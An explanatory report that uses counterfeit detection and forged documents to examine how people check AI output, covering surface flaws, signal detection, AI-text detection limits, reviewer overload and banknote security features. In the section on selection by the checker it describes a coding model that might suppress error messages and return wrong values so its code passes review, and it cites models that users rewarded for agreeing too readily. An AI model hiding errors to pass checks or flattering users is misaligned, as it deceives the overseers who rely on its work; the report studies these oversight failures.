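# Oversight that relies on surface flaws: what counterfeiting and forged documents teach about checking AI output

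## What is a surface flaw, and what can it tell a checker?

People who handle banknotes, identity documents or the output of AI models often decide whether to accept an item by looking for something wrong with it. A cashier sees that the fine lines in the border of a $50 note run together, and hands it back. A reviewer of an AI model's work finds a clumsy sentence in the summary, or a program that crashes as soon as it starts, and sends the work back. Both reject the item without running a test or asking where it came from.

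The U.S. Secret Service has recommended the cashier's method. In *How To Detect Counterfeit Money*, a page of public advice that was online in 2012, the agency told people to hold a suspect note beside a genuine one and "look for differences, not similarities". It said that the portrait on a counterfeit is usually flat and lifeless, the saw-tooth points of the seals may be blunt or broken, and the serial numbers may sit unevenly. Some reviewers of AI work check it in much the same way. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without much thought. One of them did not go through much of what a coding agent (an AI system that writes and edits program files itself) was doing "unless it is not working".

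The blurred border and the clumsy sentence are surface flaws, which are defects that someone can notice by looking at an item, without testing it or tracing its source. The producer is the person, machine or AI model that makes the item, and the checker is the person or system that must accept or reject it. A crash that appears on the screen unprompted is a surface flaw, but an error that shows up only after the checker writes a special test for it is not.

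### Origin and correctness

The cashier and the reviewer inspect an item by eye in the same way, but for different reasons. The cashier is checking its origin, meaning who or what made it. The reviewer wants to know if the item is correct, which can mean that it is true, that it works, or that it does what someone asked for, regardless of who or what made it.

A counterfeit is bad because of who made it. In *On bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1988) observed that a fake may be an exact copy of the real thing, and that what is wrong with a counterfeit is how it was made, "not what it is like". A note identical to a genuine one would still be counterfeit if the central bank had not issued it. The person holding it would also lose money, since central banks do not reimburse counterfeits, according to *Finding counterfeited banknotes*, an experiment on how people use sight and touch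 to check money.

An AI answer is bad because it is wrong. If a model gives the wrong dose for a medicine, the dose is still wrong after a doctor copies it out by hand, and a correct dose is no worse for having come from a machine. Similarly, Frankfurt describes bullshit as talk that someone produces without caring whether it is true, and he adds that such talk need not be false. A listener who knows that a speaker didn't care about the truth knows something about how the statement was produced, but still has to find out whether it is true.

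Many surface flaws help answer only one of the two questions, who made the work or whether it is sound. A stock phrase that AI models overuse may suggest that a machine wrote a letter, but it doesn't show whether the facts in the letter are right. A crash shows that a program does not work, but not who wrote it. Some checkers need both answers and must find separate evidence for each, such as a teacher who wants to know whether a student wrote an essay and whether the essay is any good. The rest of this report treats the two questions separately because a method can answer one without answering the other. Proof that an AI model drafted a legal brief, for instance, would not show whether the cases in it exist.

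### Why a flaw is only indirect evidence

A blurred border on a banknote is a cue that the note may be counterfeit. A cue is something visible that tends to accompany a fact the checker cares about but cannot see. The psychologist Egon Brunswik described perception this way in his lens model. A judge sees only cues, and judges well to the extent that the cues track the hidden fact and the judge gives each one its proper weight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws on this model in its framework for human oversight. It describes a person monitoring an AI system as gathering cues until there is enough evidence to step in. This can fail because the relevant cue is not available, or because the overseer does not notice it or misreads it.

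Surface flaws are useful cues when careless work and bad work go together, and sometimes the link is strong. In *What Your Email Address Says About Your Credit Worthiness*, an interview from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, researchers described a shopping site that sold goods on credit. Customers who had mistyped their own email address defaulted about five times as often. The typing error did not cause the default. Some habit or circumstance presumably led to both, and a lender who could not see that cause could still see the typing error.

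How much a flaw is worth depends on how often it appears on bad items compared with good ones. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (share of bad items with the flaw) ÷ (share of good items with the flaw)

Suppose a flaw appears on 40 of 100 bad items and 2 of 100 good ones, so that it is 20 times as common on bad items. Of the 42 items with the flaw, 40 are bad, so a checker who sees it can reject the item with about 95% confidence. But 60 of the 158 items without the flaw are also bad, so finding no flaw lowers the chance that an item is bad only from 50% to 38%. Here the flaw is strong evidence that an item is bad, while its absence is weak evidence that an item is good, and it is easy to treat the two as equally strong. The ratio of 20 also applies only to a particular producer at a particular time, and it can change when the producer does.

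Even when a flaw is real, a checker can read too much into it. Teachers tend to mark down an essay's argument when the spelling is bad, even if the argument is the same. The opposite mistake is to assume that work without surface flaws is sound. Dissanayake and colleagues designed a programming experiment in which participants could make this mistake. Their coding agent sometimes delivered correct code, sometimes faulty code that visibly failed the checks provided, and sometimes code with a silent defect, a real error in work that looks finished and passes those checks. To find a silent defect, participants had to read the code closely, reason about the requirements or write their own tests.

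*The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper in favour of handing code inspection over to AI agents, claims that human reviewers are good at finding surface-level issues but unreliable at finding deep errors of logic. According to the paper, reviewers approve an agent's code because it looks correct, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort. This description of reviewers suits the paper's conclusion, so the claim needs evidence from elsewhere.

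### Hit rate and false-alarm rate

To judge a checker, we have to count two kinds of mistake, accepting a bad item and rejecting a good one. The hit rate is the share of bad items the checker rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good items the checker rejects.

Researchers from the Dutch and German central banks measured both for euro notes in *Does banknote quality affect counterfeit detection?* (Van der Horst, Eschelbach and colleagues, 2016). They gave 261 cashiers and 250 consumers 200 notes each, including 20 counterfeits that had previously been in circulation, and asked them to sort the genuine from the counterfeit by hand. The table gives the average counts per person, with an imaginary checker added at the bottom.

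| Checker | Counterfeits rejected (of 20) | Counterfeits accepted | Genuine notes rejected (of 180) | Genuine notes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 17.6 | 2.4 | 8.6 | 171.4 |
| Consumers | 15.8 | 4.2 | 14.9 | 165.1 |
| Someone who rejects every note | 20 | 0 | 180 | 0 |

The cashiers had a hit rate of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 4.8%, compared with 79% and 8.3% for the consumers. A checker who rejected every note would have a perfect hit rate but be useless, so van der Horst and colleagues don't judge people by hit rate alone. Overall accuracy also misleads, because a person who accepted all 200 notes without looking would catch no counterfeits but still be right about 180 notes, or 90%.

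Researchers often combine the two rates into a single measure of sensitivity, meaning the ability to tell good from bad. The measure comes from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with yes-or-no judgments under uncertainty, and its usual form is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A checker who cannot tell the items apart rejects good and bad ones equally often and scores zero. Applied to the group averages in the table, the formula gives about 2.8 for the cashiers and 2.2 for the consumers. What sensitivity leaves out is bias, the checker's general readiness to say "fake".

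One result of the euro experiment shows why the separation matters. Many central banks had assumed that counterfeits are easier to spot among clean notes, and some withdrew dirty notes partly for that reason. Cashiers who received clean sets did catch more counterfeits, by 0.87 out of 20, as the banks expected. But false-alarm rates were also higher in the clean sets, by 1.5 percentage points on average, and sensitivity did not improve for cashiers or consumers. Clean notes made people more suspicious without making them better at telling counterfeits from genuine notes. Genuine notes that looked brand new had the highest false-alarm rate, with participants calling 14.7% of them counterfeit, against 6.5% of genuine notes overall. People seem to have mistaken their crispness for a defect.

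Both rates also have to be judged against how common bad items are. Counterfeits made up a tenth of the notes in the experiment, far more than a shop would see. If 50 notes in every million were counterfeit, a cashier with the same two rates would catch 44 of the 50 and refuse about 48,000 genuine notes, or roughly a thousand for each counterfeit caught. No shop would tolerate that, and real cashiers probably do not behave that way, because people generally become less likely to call an item fake as fakes become rarer. This reduces both false alarms and hits.

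The same counting works for AI output. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who watch AI systems for inaccurate and unfair outputs. A hit is a bad output that the overseer catches, and a false alarm is a sound output that the overseer overrules. A reviewer who rejects everything an AI model produces will catch every error but also reject all the correct work.

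### Flaws and security features

A checker who looks for flaws depends on the producer's mistakes. The issuer of a banknote or passport (the authority entitled to make it) can give the checker something better to look for by deliberately building in a security feature, which is easy to check and hard to copy. *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993), a National Research Council study of how to protect US notes, similarly describes the ideal as designs that people recognise easily and forgers find difficult to duplicate.

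Features differ in who can check them. An overt feature needs no equipment, and Wilson, writing about the authentication of packaging, notes that untrained people can often verify one. A watermark, for example, is a picture that papermakers form by varying the density of the fibres, and it appears when someone holds the sheet up to the light. A covert feature needs a detector or a specialist. Reconnaissance, a publisher that serves the currency industry, says in *Covert security feature* that the general public usually does not know such features exist. Its *Level 1, 2, 3 and 4 security features* describes a finer scale used by the European Central Bank. Level 1 features are for the naked eye, level 2 features need a simple tool that a retailer might keep by the till, level 3 features are hidden substances that only sensors in high-speed sorting machines can read, and level 4 features need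 forensic examination.

The US government's card *Tips to Spot Easy-to-Detect Counterfeit Notes* lists both surface flaws and security features. The flaws are foreign writing, the word "Replica", or the phrase "For Motion Picture Use Only", and checking for them will catch film props and little else. The card recommends security features as the best way to tell whether a note is genuine, and explains how to check them. Genuine paper feels slightly rough, the number in the lower right corner of current notes changes from copper to green when the holder tilts the note, and a watermark and a thread show up against the light.

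A checker who looks for flaws is hoping that the producer made a mistake. If no flaw turns up, the producer may be genuine or merely careful, which is the 38% problem in the invented example above. A checker can instead look for a feature that every genuine item is known to have. If the feature is missing, the checker has a strong reason to reject the item, however good the rest looks. Its presence is reassuring as long as it remains hard to copy. For example, the Secret Service explained that genuine US banknote paper has tiny red and blue fibres embedded in it, and that counterfeiters often print red and blue lines on the surface to imitate them. The embedded fibres are the feature, and the printed lines are a flaw that a checker can see only by looking closely.

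An apparent mistake can be a deliberate security feature. *Identity Document and Banknote Security Forensics* (Centeno, Terrades and colleagues, 2019) recounts that in 1739 Benjamin Franklin deliberately misspelled "Pennsylvania" on the bills he printed to catch forgers who corrected it. A checker who treated misspellings as signs of forgery would have rejected the genuine bills and accepted the corrected forgeries.

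Security features of this kind help show where something came from. A banknote's watermark, for example, is evidence of who made the paper. An AI developer can likewise mark a model's answers as coming from that model, but the mark will appear on right and wrong answers alike.

Features also help only if somebody checks them. The National Research Council observed that people have always taken and passed on money without examining it closely, so a counterfeiter needs only a copy good enough to pass once. Centeno and colleagues point out that the first person to handle a forged note or passport is more likely to be a shop assistant, a bank clerk or an immigration officer than a forensic examiner, and that most counterfeits go unnoticed at this first step.

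## Why do flaws become less useful as the producer improves?

A surface flaw is worth looking for only while bad items show it much more often than good ones. That gap can close as the producer improves. A good appearance may become easy to produce, or the checker's rejections may remove the visible errors and leave the rest. Bad items may come to look so much like good ones that nobody could tell them apart by eye. People also miss visible flaws when bad items are rare or there are too many items to read.

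The work doesn't have to get worse. A producer may make fewer errors while the checker accepts more of them, or may make so few that checking hardly matters. Which one occurs depends on what happens to the errors that don't show.

### Cheap imitation

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) when a visible sign can stand in for a hidden quality. In his model, employers can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. Suppose employers pay a wage of 2 to anyone with at least y units of education and 1 to everyone else. Each unit costs an unproductive worker 1 and a productive worker half that, perhaps because studying comes more easily to productive workers. Meeting the requirement raises either worker's wage by 1, but it costs the unproductive worker y and the productive worker y/2. If y is between 1 and 2, only productive workers gain by meeting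 the requirement, so it separates the two groups even if the education teaches them nothing.

If the cost to unproductive workers also falls to a half, both groups face the same cost, so either both get the education or neither does. Education is then no longer an informative sign of productivity, because no requirement can separate the groups without a difference in cost.

A research paper's reference list has lost some of its value in this way. It used to suggest that the author had read the works on it, because finding them took effort, but a language model can write the list without any reading. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a proposal for limiting how much material reaches human reviewers, reports that about one in twenty papers accepted at two computer-science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented. Readers may keep trusting such signs after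 they stop taking effort to produce. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper on human oversight, reviews studies in which people took fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as evidence that an AI answer was accurate.

Restoring the effort once required of bad producers is difficult, as the history of junk email suggests. Engineers once proposed making a sender's computer solve a small puzzle for each message. As Naito explains, this fails when a puzzle easy enough for honest senders is trivial for spammers with more computing power. The added work has to burden bad producers more than honest ones.

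Some flaws are useful evidence however little effort the work took. A crash, for example, is still good evidence that a program has a fault. But a model that has learned to write programs that start may still write ones that give wrong results.

### Selection by the checker

A checker's rejections also shape what the producer makes next. A forger whose notes are repeatedly rejected will try to find out why, and a developer who trains a model on reviewers' ratings rewards whatever the reviewers approved of. Both correct only the errors that somebody noticed.

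Naito considers reviewers who receive V items, each with probability p of containing an error, and who detect an error with probability d. They see Vpd errors and miss Vp(1 − d). With 1,000 items, an error rate of 10% and a detection rate of 80%, they see 80 errors and miss 20, so they can give the producer feedback only on the 80.

A producer can eliminate a visible flaw by correcting the underlying error or by hiding the sign of it. A coding model penalised for crashes might repair the fault, or it might write code that suppresses the error message and carries on with a wrong value. Reviewers who look only for crashes will approve both programs. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because the model is rewarded for whatever passes.

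Mitchell and colleagues warn that the process could reinforce itself. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and long use of AI systems may make the people giving that feedback less attentive, so later models would be trained on poorer judgments. The paper also cites evidence that people can approve of inaccurate output. People preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily, and users of Anthropic's model Claude gave favourable ratings to conversations that had left them with less accurate beliefs. These findings concern what users like, and the feedback loop is still a prediction. Experiments on training by human approval test it more directly.

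This kind of selection also happens only when the checker's approval is the main criterion. A developer who learns about hidden errors from later complaints, or from tests that don't depend on appearance, can reduce those errors too.

### Overlap

Even a checker who knows every visible difference between two kinds of item can only do so well if the differences are small. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit of this kind for telling AI text from human text. It applies to any detector, whether a person or a program:

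AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

TV is the total variation distance between the AI model's text and a human writer's. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines it as the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the probability that the model produces a text in the set and the probability that the human does. It is 0 if the two are equally likely to produce any given text, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

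AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the detector tells AI text from human text. The detector gives each text a score and calls it AI-written if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and the curve plots the first against the second. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 1/2 and perfect detection gives 1.

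If TV is 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, so even the best possible detector would rank such a pair correctly only 68% of the time. By the same reasoning, the hit rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most TV. At a TV of 0.2, a teacher who accepts wrongly accusing 1% of honest students could catch at most 21% of the AI essays. Catching 90% of them at that false-alarm rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

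Sadasivan and colleagues assume that better models have a smaller TV, which their theorem does not prove, and they test this assumption in two ways. In one test, small neural networks learned to imitate artificial three-word sequences. In the other, the researchers compared human web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, after sorting GPT-2's vocabulary into only five groups. Larger models came closer to the original in both tests. This is weak evidence about current models, because their developers train them to be useful assistants and not simply to reproduce ordinary human writing.

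Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a checker often has more than one text to examine. Small differences add up over many samples, so detection stays possible unless the two sources are identical. The number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows roughly as 1/TV², so halving the distance requires about four times as many. In one test, a simple detector's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it received two passages from the same source instead of one. Rewording the AI text with another model reduced detection by about 15%, though longer passages still helped.

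This reply works well for a social media account with hundreds of posts if one source wrote them all. It is less useful for a single short letter or for an essay that a student and a model wrote together. It is also consistent with the original limit, since both results imply that a checker needs more text as the two sources become more alike.

The limit holds for any two groups of items, including right and wrong answers. If the two look almost the same, even careful inspection can't reliably sort them. Extra samples help much less with answers than with accounts. A hundred posts from one account are all evidence about who runs it, but a hundred answers from one model show at best how often the model is wrong, so the checker still has to judge the next answer. A checker can avoid the limit by using evidence other than appearance. For example, right and wrong programs that look identical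 may behave quite differently when run.

### Rarity and volume

People also miss flaws that they are able to see. One cause is the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% as the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

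Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, found a similar pattern in a hospital. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists, where about 1% of cases were positive. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, where half had cancer, and missed 12% on average. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the hospital. The second reading took place in a laboratory, so rarity was not the only difference, but one would expect radiologists to try harder in the hospital, where they believed the patients were real.

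Experience does not seem to stop people who check identity documents from missing a larger share of fakes when fakes are rare. In three online experiments with more than 2,200 participants, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021, *When experience does not promote expertise*) asked people whether the photo on an ID card or passport showed the person beside it. Both professionals and untrained participants accepted a larger share of mismatches when only 10% of the documents were fake. The professionals in the two larger experiments included police officers, border officers and bouncers, though their jobs were self-reported to a survey company.

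Other results on face matching are mixed. Papesh and Goldinger found that people missed nearly 50% of mismatches when mismatches made up a tenth of the trials, compared with 25% when they made up half, according to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*. But *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites two studies that found no significant difference in performance.

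The wider evidence on visual search is stronger. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people became much less willing to report a target when targets were rare, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. Feedback after every trial made the shift larger, probably because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, so the pooled figure may be too high. The misses may also have a simpler cause. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributed most of the misses among its 60 participants to drifting attention.

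Rarity alone does not cancel out the benefit of having fewer errors, because checkers miss a larger share of them but fewer in total. At Wolfe's rates, checkers would miss 35 targets in 1,000 images containing 500, and three in 1,000 images containing 10.

That can change if the number of items grows. Naito writes the limit on reviewers' time as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of items, L is the time that a proper review of each one takes, and C is the time available. A team with 100 hours can give six minutes each to 1,000 items. If AI tools triple the number of items, the team must either cut the time to two minutes or leave 2,000 items unread. Patent offices offer some evidence of what happens next. Promotions that reduced examiners' time per application led to less searching and more grants, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

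The effort of writing an application used to limit how many were filed. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and the trade press linked the increase to AI drafting. Naito argues that hiring cannot keep up if work grows by a percentage each year while staff numbers grow by a fixed amount. If work grows by 30% a year, doubling an otherwise constant staff once would postpone the overload by only 2.6 years. Better accuracy may not be enough either. If a review agency halves its error rate but receives three times as many applications, it will approve one and a half times as many harmful ones.

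The argument applies where anyone can submit and no mechanical test can establish correctness. Naito describes the inequality as a hypothesis that nobody has yet calibrated. But a single user can face a similar overload. AI agents often ask for permission before they act, and Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people keep approving requests without paying much attention to them.

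### Can fewer errors mean more accepted errors?

Suppose a producer makes 1,000 items, 100 of them bad, and 80 of the bad ones look bad. A checker who rejects those 80 and nothing else accepts 920 items, of which 20 (2.2%) are bad.

The producer then improves and makes only 40 bad items, but only four of them look bad. The checker accepts the other 996 items, of which 36 (3.6%) are bad. The producer makes 60% fewer errors, yet the person who relies on the accepted items receives almost twice as many bad ones. The check used to reduce the share of bad items from 10% to 2.2%, but now it only reduces it from 4% to 3.6%.

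The table adds two other ways the producer could improve, and in both the checker again finds just four bad items.

| Case | Bad items | Look bad | Slip through | Share of accepted items that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before improvement | 100 | 80 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Hidden errors increase | 40 | 4 | 36 | 3.6% |
| Hidden errors stay the same | 24 | 4 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Hidden errors fall as fast as visible ones | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.1% |

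In the last case, the accepted work is far better than before, but checking by eye is now hardly worth the trouble. The checker must look through 1,000 items to catch four bad ones. At the 4.8% false-alarm rate of the cashiers in the euro experiment, the checker would also reject about 48 good items.

The number of accepted errors is the total number of errors multiplied by the share the checker misses, so it rises if that share grows by a larger factor than the total shrinks. This happens in the case where hidden errors increase: the total falls by a factor of 2.5 (from 100 to 40), but the share missed grows by a factor of 4.5 (from 20% to 90%). If hidden errors instead fall as fast as visible ones, the share missed stays at 20% and the user gets the full benefit of the improvement.

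Rejections drop from 80 to four in all three cases, so a checker cannot tell from them which has happened. A checker who assumes that errors have become 20 times rarer will estimate that there are five bad items. If hidden errors have increased, there are actually 40, so the checker underestimates them eightfold and trusts the producer too much.

Trust matters because it affects how hard people check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, models a worker who weighs the time spent checking a draft against the time lost if an error gets through. In the main example, an error takes an average of five minutes to find and ten to repair, but loses 600 minutes if missed. Checking is worthwhile only while the model's error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that threshold, a worker who knows the true error rate checks just long enough that errors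 remain in 0.85% of drafts, whatever the model's error rate. A better model therefore saves the worker time but does not reduce errors in the finished work. Once the model's error rate falls below the threshold, the worker stops checking, and the finished work then improves as the model does.

The model assumes that errors stay equally easy to find. If the remaining errors took 20 minutes to find instead of five, the threshold would rise to 20/590, or 3.4%. If the AI erred more often than that, a worker with an accurate view of it would let through four times as many errors as before.

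Misplaced trust makes the problem worse. Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-drafted briefs, each containing nine figures, against company filings. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When the prompt gave a tenth of that rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. This was a small test of a single AI model, so it shows little about how people would behave.

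A checker can estimate the real error rate by auditing a sample of accepted items with a method that does not depend on how they look. In the table's worst case, a thorough audit of 100 accepted items would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one bad item, compared with 10% in the best case. Showing that a model no longer needs checking takes a larger audit. Lijo calculates that someone would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the model's error rate is below 0.85%.

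## What did central banks do when office machines could copy banknotes?

Until the 1980s, a banknote's main protection was that it was hard to engrave. Craftsmen cut the portrait and the fine lines around it into metal plates, and a high-pressure process called intaglio printed the image in raised ink. Forgers using other methods could only approximate it, and cashiers looked for the blurred shading and broken lines these methods left. In Spence's terms, fine detail cost far less for an issuer that already had the plates and presses than for almost anyone else. Colour copiers, scanners and ink-jet printers removed that difference in cost. The National Research Council explained in its 1993 study of US notes that these machines had enough resolution and colour accuracy to come very close to the look of an engraved image, and that most of the new ones took virtually no skill to use.

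### Cheaper machines, more producers

In 1985 only two companies sold colour copiers, for more than $40,000 each. By 1992, 21 companies made colour copiers or printers, and by the time of the study one office copier sold for $13,500. The study's committee expected ink-jet printers to cost $1,000 or less by 1995, and a home computer with a scanner and colour printer about $2,500.

Copiers and printers produced about $1 million in counterfeit US notes in 1990, $2 million in 1991 and $6–8 million in 1992. These were still a small part of the problem. About 90% of counterfeits came from lithographic presses, which took skill and special equipment to run. In 1991, $17.1 million in counterfeits of all kinds entered circulation in the United States. The committee worried about how fast copying was growing and who was doing it.

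Counterfeiting with ink-jet printers was growing fastest. The Secret Service had seen only a few ink-jet notes before October 1992, but in the next nine months it recorded 205 apparently unrelated cases. They involved about 2,300 notes with a face value of some $66,000, or around 11 notes per case. The sums were small, but because the cases seemed unrelated, the police had 205 producers to find. The $20 note was the most common, with 115 cases. In 23 of those, someone had passed a single note, and in 18 others just two.

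### Three classes of counterfeiter

The committee sorted counterfeiters by their skill and resources, and recommended a different defence against each class.

Class I is the casual or opportunistic counterfeiter, someone who would not normally be considered a criminal. The committee imagined an office worker who suddenly needs a few hundred dollars and is alone with a colour copier at the end of the day. The best deterrent is a feature that makes a straightforward copy look obviously wrong, because many people in this class would give up rather than do the substantial extra work needed to pass it.

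Class II is the petty criminal, who will put in considerable effort but has little money or equipment. The committee recommended several features against this class, aimed at different copying methods, including office machines, photography and offset printing. Change machines should be able to detect at least one of these features. The committee proposed the same defence against hackers, people with technical knowledge who might try counterfeiting for the challenge.

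Class III is the professional group, sometimes with government backing and equipment close to that of the official printers. The committee assumed that such a group could eventually imitate any visible feature, so it recommended combining overt and covert features and changing them often enough to keep the forger's task large and difficult.

The committee judged casual counterfeiters the greatest threat to US currency, even though professionals made the best copies. Professionals buy special supplies, involve many people and print in bulk, so the Secret Service could usually find enough leads to track them down. That approach had worked before. About a third of the paper money in circulation in 1863 was fake, but the National Research Council recounts that a few counterfeiters were responsible for most of it, and they needed skills and materials that investigators could trace. With office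 machines, many people could each make a few notes without special skills or materials, so a poor copy that investigators couldn't trace could be a bigger problem than an excellent one from a large printing operation.

Later figures fit this reasoning. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) reports that in fiscal year 2005, people in the United States passed $56.2 million in counterfeit dollars, while police there seized $14.7 million before it could circulate. Abroad, $4.8 million was passed and $20.3 million was seized. Foreign cash handlers generally examine dollars more carefully, so forgers there need better equipment and larger operations, which police can raid. The comparison is imperfect because a sizeable portion of the counterfeits passed in the United States came from abroad.

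By 2006 the National Research Council was sorting counterfeiters into five classes. It separated state-sponsored counterfeiters from other professionals and added a class for "primitive" counterfeiters, who alter genuine notes by hand. It also warned that the boundaries between classes were weakening. Counterfeiters could share expertly prepared image files and find suppliers online, so a petty criminal might work at a professional level without knowing anyone in the trade.

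### What a copier cannot reproduce

For the new security features, issuers looked for properties of a note that an ordinary colour copier does not reproduce. Such a copier records the light that a sheet reflects, at a limited resolution, and prints the result in ordinary inks or toner. The United States had applied the same principle in 1861, when it began printing notes in green ink because the cameras of the time recorded only black and white.

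| Feature | How a checker finds it | What an ordinary copy lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Hold the note up to the light | The picture is in the paper itself and appears only when light passes through |
| Security thread | Hold the note up to the light | The strip is embedded in the paper |
| Colour-shifting ink | Tilt the note | The copy has one fixed colour, because ordinary ink does not change with the angle |
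| Microprinting | Use a magnifying glass | The letters blur if they are too small for the machine's resolution |
| Magnetic, infrared and ultraviolet properties | Use a machine with the right sensors | Matching the visible colour does not reproduce these properties |

The basic design of US notes had changed little since 1929. The first response to copiers was a modest one, adding a thread and microprinting, starting with the $100 notes of Series 1990. A fuller redesign followed with Series 1996, which added ink that shifted from green to black and a watermark that repeated the portrait. Later $10, $20 and $50 notes used a copper-to-green ink, which people in tests recognised more easily.

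Machines check different features of a banknote than people do. A cheap reader in a vending machine may sense only the pattern of infrared ink, while an expensive one may take ten or more measurements. Commercial readers can detect magnetic or infrared features that people cannot see, but they do not use the watermark or the microprinting. A counterfeit that travels from a shop to a bank may therefore have to pass both a person's check and a machine's, which have little in common.

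The National Research Council gave two reasons for layering features. Someone willing to take an extra step can imitate any single feature well enough to pass a note once, and a note that relied on one dominant feature would give forgers a single target. If each feature requires a different process to imitate, every addition takes the forger more time. This works best against small producers, because a week's work imitating a thread makes little sense for ten notes, but a professional can use that work for ten thousand. The committee accepted that very little would stop a dedicated professional, and hoped only to cause delays by periodically adding new features.

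Eighteen months after the thread was introduced, a skilled counterfeiter passed a note with an imitation thread. Forgers could also avoid the thread by copying the earlier design. The United States had never recalled its old notes, which were still legal tender, and in mid-1993 only about half of the $20, $50 and $100 notes in circulation had a thread. Until the older notes wore out, a missing thread did not show that a note was counterfeit.

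The committee's forecast about machines proved correct. The 2007 study reports that digital methods accounted for less than 1% of the counterfeits detected in the United States in 1995 and 54% in 2005. Yet the value of counterfeits passed there had stayed at roughly $40–50 million a year. That was at least double the fiscal year 1993 figure of $20 million, but much less than it would have been if copier counterfeits had kept doubling every year. The redesigns may be part of the reason, though nobody can say how many counterfeits there would have been without them. In 2006 the National Research Council concluded that a flat printed image, viewed casually in reflected light, gave much less protection than it once had.

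### Canada's surge

Canada's experience shows more clearly what happens when a design fails. The usual measure of counterfeiting is parts per million (ppm), the number of counterfeits found in a year for every million genuine notes in circulation.

Counterfeiters took 13 years to begin attacking Canada's 1954 notes heavily, according to *The Canadian Journey*, a history by Bank of Canada staff Moxley, Meubus and Brown. In 1973 counterfeits of the $50 note exceeded 950 parts per million, and shops were reluctant to take the note for years afterwards. The Bank responded with a multicoloured series whose background tints offset presses could not easily match. It then spent 16 years developing a foil patch that shifted from gold to green, to prepare for colour copiers. The patch first appeared on the $50 note in December 1989 and protected the higher denominations for most of the 1990s.

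That success made further spending harder to justify. Counterfeiting was fairly low in the mid-1990s, the federal government was cutting costs, and the spread of debit cards suggested that people would soon need less cash. The Bank decided it might be cheaper to buy features from the banknote industry than to develop its own. It planned to print its next series on Luminus, a sheet of plastic between two layers of paper, but the supplier withdrew its offer in December 1999. The new $10 note came out in January 2001 on cotton paper, with three shiny maple leaves improvised to replace the image that Luminus would have carried inside it.

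Later that year, high-quality counterfeits of the old $100 note began to appear between Windsor and Montréal, with a copy of the colour-shifting patch. More than 60,000 eventually turned up. At the peak, about one in ten Canadian retailers displayed signs refusing $100 notes, which kept out the counterfeits but also every genuine note. By 2004 counterfeits of the $20 note had reached 601 ppm, and those of the new $10 note 1,292 ppm.

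The Bank of Canada issued more secure $20, $50 and $100 notes in 2004, with a holographic stripe, a watermark, a colour-shifting thread and a number that looked complete only when the note was held up to the light. It upgraded the $10 note in 2005 and the $5 note in 2006, and began to replace paper with polymer, a type of plastic, in 2011.

| Year | Counterfeits passed | Rate (ppm) | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
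| 2004 | 552,700 | about 470 | Stronger $20, $50 and $100 notes issued |
| 2005 | 402,568 | 326 | Upgraded $10 note issued |
| 2006 | 287,088 | 221 | Upgraded $5 note issued in November |
| 2010 | 53,536 | 35 | Last full year before polymer |
| 2014 | 62,418 | 36 | Polymer in use for about three years |
| 2024 | 22,478 | 9 | Latest official rate |
| 2025 | 42,204 | about 17 | Latest official count |

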